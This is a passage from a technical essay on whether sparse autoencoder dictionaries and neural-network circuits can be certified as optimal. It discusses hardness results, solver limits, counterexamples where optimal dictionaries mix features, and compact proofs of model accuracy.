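Hardness results like these come from specially constructed examples. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) instead studies random data, where finding a nearly optimal solution appears easy.

Suppose $n$ people must split into two teams, and each pair $i, j$ has a random number $W_{ij}$ that is added to the score if they are on the same team and subtracted if they are not. If each entry of $x$ is $\pm1/\sqrt n$ according to the person's team, the problem is to maximise $x^\top Wx$, which is this score up to scaling. For large $n$, with the usual scaling of $W$, the largest value of $x^\top Wx$ is about 1.526. Assuming a widely believed conjecture from statistical physics, a fast algorithm can find a split whose value is as close to that as we like.

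The largest eigenvalue of $W$ gives a simple upper bound of about 2, which is 31% above the true maximum. Bandeira and colleagues argue that no fast method can reliably prove any constant bound below 2. An algorithm can therefore find a nearly optimal solution to this problem without being able to prove that the solution is nearly optimal.

Rotating $W$ so that one particular split scores almost 2 produces a second kind of random matrix. As far as anyone knows, no fast method can distinguish these matrices from ordinary random ones. But a fast method that could prove a bound of 1.9 for ordinary matrices could be used to distinguish them, because it could never prove that bound for the rotated matrices, where the bound is false.

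The conclusion depends on a conjecture that fast methods can't distinguish two kinds of data if simple polynomials of the data can't. Researchers believe it holds for many problems but have not proved it. If it holds here, every convex relaxation solvable in polynomial time has the same limit, including sum-of-squares relaxations of any fixed degree.

A similar gap may exist for dictionaries. To prove that no dictionary reconstructs some activations with fewer than 30 active features, a method must distinguish those activations from any data that does have a sparser dictionary. If no fast method can make that distinction, none can reliably prove the bound, even if training has already found the optimum. The optimality gap would then reflect the limits of the bounding method instead of a fault in the SAE.

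Nobody has proved this for dictionary learning, and real activations are not random matrices. There is also some evidence in the other direction, since the sum-of-squares algorithm of Barak, Kelner and Steurer recovers some planted dictionaries. It is unclear whether real activations are closer to that case or to random matrices.

### A million tokens and thirty-seven thousand neurons

For a million tokens, the similarity matrix in the convex dictionary problem has $10^{12}$ entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The relaxation also requires every entry to be non-negative. *A low-rank augmented Lagrangian method for doubly nonnegative relaxations* (Hou, Tang and Toh, 2025) attributes the difficulty of such problems to their huge numbers of variables and constraints.

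According to *RiNNAL+* (2025), standard interior-point solvers need on the order of $n^6$ operations per step for an $n\times n$ matrix, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the work by 64. A more specialised solver works well up to about $n=2{,}000$, but matrices with 3,000 or more rows remain very difficult.

Some semidefinite programmes are much easier. *cuHALLaR* (2025) solves one whose matrix has more than eight million rows and columns in 142 seconds on a graphics processor, and *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that another solver handles certain matrices with 170 million rows within minutes. These solvers avoid storing the whole matrix by writing it as $FF^\top$, where $F$ has few columns. This works only if a low-rank solution exists.

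The dictionary relaxation is a poor fit for this method because its diagonal optimum has rank equal to the number of tokens. A million tokens would also require about $5\times10^{11}$ non-negativity constraints, while *cuHALLaR* reports up to about $3\times10^8$.

Sum-of-squares relaxations can keep the limit on width, but they grow even faster. The forty-activation experiment used a 55-by-55 matrix for each token. With 537 million dictionary entries, each matrix would have about $10^{17}$ rows.

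Proofs about circuits depend on network verifiers, which developers compare in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of test problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. The competition results are only a rough guide to how verifiers would perform in circuit search, which needs many separate answers about several copies of a network.

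The largest network in Hadad and colleagues' circuit experiments had 72 components, and each test took about 41 seconds on average. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons. If each test still took 41 seconds on the same hardware, testing each neuron once would take 18 days, and testing every pair for blocking sets would take almost 900 years. Each test would probably also be much harder.

### Real networks have structure

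Trained networks are neither worst cases nor random, so a proof may be able to use their regularities. This is the best response to the objection from worst-case hardness, and these regularities may also make short proofs possible.

Simas gives several examples of structure that makes a deletion easier to check. If a system's inputs interact only in small overlapping groups arranged like a tree, a computer can check a deletion in time proportional to the size of the tree. Symmetry can help even more. If swapping patches never changed the digit classifier's decision, only the number of patches at each brightness level would matter, which would reduce the 4.3 billion possible inputs to 969 cases. But the patches of a real digit are not interchangeable, and the dense layers of a language model don't split into small groups.

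*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) finds the same effect when comparing kinds of model. Checking whether a given set of input features is enough to fix a prediction takes polynomial time for decision trees but is coNP-complete for multilayer networks.

Simas's running times don't include the work needed to find the structure and prove that it exists. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against trained networks having structure that makes circuit search easy in general. They suggest that redundancy might help, since it gives a search more circuits to find. But redundancy also produces competing explanations, and it makes small blocking sets rarer, which weakens lower bounds.

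For a single input, we can also translate the circuit problem into a logical formula and use a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for variable settings that make the formula true. SAT solvers often do well on NP-complete problems, and many can write out a proof when no solution exists, but that proof may be extremely long.

### Samples and single layers

Working on part of the data or part of the network makes the problem smaller, but it doesn't make the smaller problem any easier for its size.

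For SAEs, random batches of tokens can provide a statistical lower bound on the loss. The best dictionary for the whole dataset has the same expected loss on a random batch as on the whole dataset, and the batch's own best dictionary does at least as well on that batch. The lowest possible loss on a batch is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest possible loss on the dataset, so averaging proved lower bounds from many random batches estimates a valid lower bound for the dataset. This bound holds with statistical confidence rather than certainty, but it doesn't require processing every batch.

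The limit on dictionary width has no effect unless a batch has more tokens than the dictionary has columns. Batches of 2,000 tokens would be too small for an SAE with 131,072 features but might work for one with 512, provided the relaxation keeps the limit of 512.

If faithfulness is monotone, we can compute a lower bound on circuit size one layer at a time. Adding every component from all other layers to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful, so the circuit must contain at least the minimum number of components needed from the remaining layer. The sum of these minimums across layers is a lower bound on the size of the whole circuit. For GPT-2's MLP neurons, working by layer reduces the number of pairs to test from 680 million to 57 million. The bound may be loose because it misses blocking sets that span several layers.

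### Bounds that are only roughly right

Many questions about decompositions don't need an exact answer. If an SAE uses 60 features per token, a proof that every alternative needs at least 30 would rule out a tenfold improvement. The bound of 2 in the team problem is useful in the same way, since it proves that no split is more than 31% better than the best one found.

A rough bound can be enough to show that a decomposition is close to optimal, even where certifying the exact optimum on typical data is infeasible. Using one doesn't avoid worst-case hardness, because Tillmann's theorem also rules out fast methods that are guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the optimum for exact sparse dictionaries. The bounds available for SAEs, such as the one-feature-per-token bound, are often too rough.

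### Proofs with millions of lines

AI systems now write formal proofs that run to millions of lines, and software checks every step. This makes long, tedious arguments practical without anyone having to trust the system that wrote them. These systems could help most by finding structure in a particular network and proving that it is there.

A formal proof can also use arguments that a relaxation can't. In the covering problem with ten components, weighting the pair constraints gave a lower bound of 5, but one sentence of ordinary reasoning proved that the minimum is 9. An AI system might find similar shortcuts for real circuits.

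But a proof with millions of lines still can't check the $10^{31}$ possible 12-edge circuits in Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 one by one. If a claim has no short proof, an AI system can't write one. Hardness on random data also applies to AI systems, because a system that finishes in practical time is itself a fast algorithm.

The amount of data is a more ordinary problem. A theorem about the SAE loss on a million tokens involves about four billion activation values, and writing each arithmetic step into a formal proof would be very inefficient. A more practical approach would be to prove once that a checking program is correct, then run it on the activations and dual vectors. This would make large numerical certificates trustworthy, but someone would still have to find dual vectors that give a tight bound.

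## What a certificate would add to a claim about a model

Suppose an SAE has an average loss of 9 on a million activations, with 3 from reconstruction error and 6 from the L1 penalty. Someone proves that no SAE of the same width has a loss below 8.5 on those activations. The SAE's loss is then within 0.5 of the minimum, which is a result about the optimisation problem. Researchers usually want to claim something about the model, and each such claim needs further premises.

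### No much sparser description

A small gap comes closest to supporting the claim that "this layer has no much sparser description of this kind". If a rival dictionary reconstructs at least as well, its error term is at most 3, so its penalty must be at least 5.5 and its average L1 can be at most 8.3% lower. But if we allow the rival an error term of 4, its penalty could be as low as 4.5 and its average L1 25% lower. Supporting the claim therefore requires both a small gap and a limit on the rival's error.

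It also depends on L1 being the right measure of sparsity, since a rival dictionary could have far fewer active features with larger strengths. "Of this kind" has to mean dictionaries of single directions, no wider than this one. Generalizing from a million recorded activations to "this layer" requires them to be a random sample of the text in question, but this step is fairly safe, as it was for random batches of tokens.

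Lower bounds would also make comparisons between layers meaningful. Suppose the best known SAE for layer 8 has a loss of 9, and a proof shows that every SAE of the same width for layer 4 has a loss of at least 11 on the same scale. Then layer 4 is harder to describe sparsely. Without the bound, the higher loss at layer 4 could just be due to poor training.

### Training or the objective?

When a feature fires on both Polish surnames and tax law, either training missed a better dictionary that separates them or the objective favours the mixture. A gap of 0.5 doesn't show that the objective favours the mixture, because a dictionary that separates the two topics might have a lower loss of 8.9.

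Showing that the objective is at fault requires a second lower bound that covers only the dictionaries that keep the topics apart. If they all have a loss of at least 9.2, even perfect training would not produce one. Showing that training is at fault requires finding a solution with a lower loss, because a large gap may only mean that the bound is loose.

Certificates would also let us compare training methods with the optimum as well as with each other. If one method reaches a loss of 9 and another reaches 9.3, a lower bound of 8.95 on the optimal loss would show that the first method has almost nothing left to gain. With a bound of 4, both might be so far from the optimum that the difference between them hardly matters.

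A certificate only measures how close a decomposition is to the optimum of its own objective. A TopK SAE and an L1 SAE could each be within 2% of their own optimum and still differ greatly in quality. To compare them, researchers would have to score both on a shared objective, such as description length, and prove a lower bound on it.

### Zero error with none of the true features

"These are the model's real features" is a much stronger claim. It follows from a small gap only if the real features are optimal for the objective and every near-optimal dictionary closely resembles them. Both conditions can fail even on artificial data.

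Tang and colleagues describe the global optima under favourable assumptions. Activations are sums of true features, and the features are so rare that they usually occur alone. The reconstruction error is then close to zero if the SAE rebuilds every lone feature:

$$w_d=D\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}w_d)\quad\text{for every true feature } d,$$

where $w_d$ is the feature's direction and $\sigma$ sets inactive entries to zero. When the SAE has more columns than there are true features, these equations have many solutions, and some of them contain none of the true features.

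For example, suppose the true features are the two axes of a plane, and the dictionary has four columns at 30, −30, 60 and 120 degrees. The first two columns, each at strength 0.577, add up to $(1,0)$, and the other two add up to $(0,1)$. A ReLU encoder can compute these codes, so the error is zero on inputs with a single active feature. The error can't be negative, so the optimality gap is also zero. Yet no column has a cosine similarity above 0.87 with a true feature.

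A tight lower bound would show that the stuck solutions described earlier, where one neuron serves several features, are not globally optimal, because their loss is positive, but it can't show that a dictionary is wrong if its error is zero.

The theorem concerns reconstruction error without an L1 penalty. A penalty would help in this example because the wrong dictionary has an L1 of 1.15 on each lone feature, compared with 1 for the true dictionary. A limit of one active feature, but not of two or more, would also exclude the wrong dictionary, because a single column can rebuild a feature only if both point in the same direction.

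The theorem also guarantees little about the quality of the true dictionary unless its features are nearly perpendicular. For a thousand true features, the guarantee improves on an SAE that always outputs zero only if no two features have a cosine similarity above 0.001.

Tang and colleagues' remedy is *feature anchoring*, a penalty that pulls some columns towards directions the researcher already trusts. On a synthetic benchmark, anchoring raised the share of the remaining true features that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%. On image embeddings, where the average embedding of each image class stood in for a true feature, the share rose from zero to 24%. A certificate for the anchored objective would not show whether the anchors are right.

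### When the true dictionary has a higher loss

In Wang and colleagues' counterexample, the true dictionary has a higher L1 than a wrong one. A limit on the number of active features can also favour a wrong dictionary. Suppose the true features are again the two axes, the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common, and the SAE can use only one of its two columns per input. With the true features as columns, it loses one of the two features on $(1,1)$, for a total squared error of 1. Turning the first column to $(0.85,0.53)$ reduces the total to 0.38.

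This mixed dictionary is globally optimal. With two columns and three inputs, at least two inputs must share a column. The best shared column leaves a squared error of 0.38 if one of the two inputs is $(1,1)$, and 1 otherwise. So the mixed dictionary has a gap of zero, and the true dictionary has a gap of 0.62.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove that this happens whenever the limit on active features is too low. They assume perpendicular true features, one column for each, and an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder. Consider the inputs on which the SAE keeps feature $i$ but has to drop feature $j$, although $j$ is present. Let $P$ be their share of all inputs, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If column $i$ turns slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\epsilon$, the expected squared error changes at the rate

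$$\frac{d\,\text{error}}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-2P\;\mathbb E[m_im_j],$$

where the average is over those inputs. The turned column recovers a little of the dropped feature. The harm on other inputs grows only with $\epsilon^2$, so a small enough turn always helps, and the true dictionary is not even a local optimum.

The theorem requires only that the two features sometimes occur together. But in the paper's experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. This may be because the trained SAEs could subtract an offset, which the theorem does not include.

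Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With a limit of five active features, the trained SAE mixed features in every column and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. The true dictionary's optimality gap was therefore at least 2.15, so a researcher who chose the dictionary with the smaller gap would discard the true one.

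A limit of 18 also produced mixed features, though many columns were correct. The true dictionary reconstructs this data perfectly at that limit, so it is a global optimum, but presumably other dictionaries reconstruct it about as well.

Training to the correct limit of 11 didn't guarantee success. SAEs that started at a limit of 2 and increased gradually to 11 ended with many wrong features, while those that started at 20 recovered the true ones. A tight lower bound on the error could reveal that failure, because the true dictionary has almost no error at a limit of 11.

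Nobody knows the correct limit for a language model. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that simple classifiers built from a few SAE features worked best when about 200 features were active per token. Most of the open-source SAEs they looked up had fewer than 100. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier can work well without the model's true features. But if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, a certificate for a typical open-source SAE could prove that a dictionary is near-optimal even though it mixes features. L1 objectives have their own wrong optima, such as dictionaries with the split and absorbed features described earlier.

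### Rare behaviour and average loss

Optimality also doesn't imply that nothing important is hidden. Suppose one token in a million activates, at strength 10, a direction that completely changes what the model does next. An SAE that ignores this direction adds at most $\tfrac12\times10^2$ to its loss on that token, or 0.00005 on average over all tokens. It could easily have an optimality gap below 0.01. With a limited width, even the best dictionary might use its columns for more common features.

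To support the claim that a decomposition leaves out nothing important, we would need a bound on how much the model's behaviour on the inputs that matter can change when we remove everything outside the decomposition. Sparsity is irrelevant to this claim, because the whole network, as an explanation of itself, leaves nothing out and isn't sparse.

The bound that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive by running a language model on an SAE's reconstructions covers average behaviour. They restrict the SAE to a pool of features that were active on a separate sample of text. The original model's expected loss $R(M)$ then satisfies

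$$R(M)\ \le\ R(S)+\epsilon+\Delta\,\eta .$$

$R(S)$ is the expected loss with the restricted reconstructions, and $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss that unrestricted reconstruction causes. $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs a feature from outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible change in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. Held-out text gives an estimate of each term, and the final bound adds a margin for sampling error.

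At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. With the margin for 10,000 held-out sequences, the bound is 7.9 bits per token. Measuring the original model directly gives a tighter bound of 5.5, so the SAE doesn't help certify the model's loss. The purpose of the 7.9-bit bound is to test whether the reconstructions preserve enough of the model's predictions for it to beat uniform guessing, which has a loss of 17.0 bits.

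At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the three terms alone add up to more than 17.0, so no amount of extra text would make the bound informative. With the layer-4 reconstructions, the model's top prediction matched its original prediction on only 0.8% of tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal attribute the improvement in later layers to better reconstructions and to the layers that follow amplifying errors less. In GPT-2, the bound hardly depends on the layer.

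Beating uniform guessing is a low standard. Layer 20 meets it with enough text, but the top prediction matches on only 36% of tokens. The average also hides rare failures.

### Worst cases near an input

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for worst cases instead. They check a layer and its transcoder side by side, as Hadad and colleagues do for circuits, using a verifier to bound every coordinate of the difference between the two outputs over a region of activations. For an SAE, they compare the output with the input. A search over possible bounds finds the smallest one the verifier can prove, and an attack that looks for large differences gives a lower limit on the true worst case.

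For the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical proved bound was below 1. The worst-case difference increased in later layers. The attacks also found larger differences there, so the looseness of the verifier's bounds doesn't explain the whole increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 SAE to reduce the verifier's bound. The bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. Attacks on the retrained SAE were also less successful. This suggests that the original SAE was far from the best available trade-off between sparsity and worst-case error, however close it was to optimal on the average loss.

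These proofs cover one layer at a time. Because the verifier can't yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model, Ladner and Althoff build a region at each layer from the activations of altered inputs. They don't prove that this region contains the activations of every similar sentence. A small difference in activations could also have a large effect on the output.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

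In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a whole model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the numbers it attends to.

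For each proof strategy, Gross and colleagues write a program that computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. They prove once that the bound holds for every model with this architecture, and then run the program on each trained model. The number of arithmetic operations it performs is a rough measure of the proof's length.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
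| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, treating related terms separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row uses the structure of the attention head to show that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter but weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

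The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and use the worst case for everything it leaves out, which can be very pessimistic. Suppose the score for the right answer is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number. One term is 5 when that number is even and 1 when it is odd, and the other is 1 when it is even and 5 when it is odd. The sum is always 6, but a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately can only guarantee 2. The last two rows of the table differ in whether the proof tracks this kind of shared dependence.

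Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that fit the explanation more closely. A compact proof therefore tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But like a single training run, it shows that a result is achievable without showing that it is the best possible, because nobody has ruled out a shorter proof with an equally tight bound.

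Researchers have already used the method to compare explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two contradictory published explanations of networks trained on the same algebraic task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted these explanations and a new one into proofs, and the new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

Writing a proof by hand for every model and task doesn't scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from a single code. If layer $l$ can magnify differences between its inputs by at most a factor $K_l$, the reconstruction error satisfies

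$$e_l\ \le\ K_l\,e_{l-1}+t_l ,$$

where $t_l$ is the new error from predicting layer $l$'s features from the previous layer's. With $K_l=2$, a new error of 0.01 at each of 12 layers and no error before them, the final bound is about 41, even if the real errors mostly cancel. The paper obtains an informative bound for a single MLP layer but not for a full model.

Part of $t_l$ comes from several features acting on the same neuron, and an ordinary sparsity penalty doesn't measure these interactions. Adding a penalty for them raised the strongest feature's average share of each neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. The crosscoder easiest to use in a proof may therefore differ from the one optimal for sparsity.

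### Is a useful decomposition enough?

Some researchers judge a decomposition by what they can do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this *pragmatic utility*, and their examples include using SAE features to remove knowledge from a model and to build more robust classifiers. A feature that reliably detects what a researcher is looking for is no less useful because a sparser dictionary exists. The results on L0 strengthen this view, because the SAEs that worked best for classification were not the sparsest.

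Under this standard, people can only test the uses they think of, so a set of features might pass every available test and still miss the one-in-a-million direction. This is a good reason to want proofs about behaviour, but it gives little support for wanting proofs of sparsity, because the sparsest dictionary could miss that direction too.

Gross and colleagues seek proofs because they want guarantees that cover all of a model's inputs. Their own results show how hard this is, since a proof of 70% accuracy gives little reassurance about a model that is right 99.9% of the time. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers. As one alternative, they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but say nobody yet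 knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, simplicity is one virtue of an explanation among several. A good explanation should also predict new observations, connect different phenomena and be *hard to vary*. They define an explanation $E$ as hard to vary if no small change to it increases

$$\log(\text{accuracy of }E)-\text{complexity of }E .$$

This condition is local, so a certificate of global optimality for the same quantity would prove more than the condition requires. A certificate with a small positive gap might not prove the condition, because a small change could still bring a slight improvement. Someone who cares mainly about this virtue would learn more from local tests, such as Dorrell's conditions for SAEs, than from a loose global bound.

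Much of the disagreement over the value of a certificate comes from the kind of claim being made. A researcher can test the claim "this feature detects Polish surnames" by checking when the feature fires and what happens after removing it, so a proof that the dictionary is optimal would add almost nothing. Experiments on one decomposition can't establish that "the model has no simpler mechanism for this task", because that claim is about every alternative.
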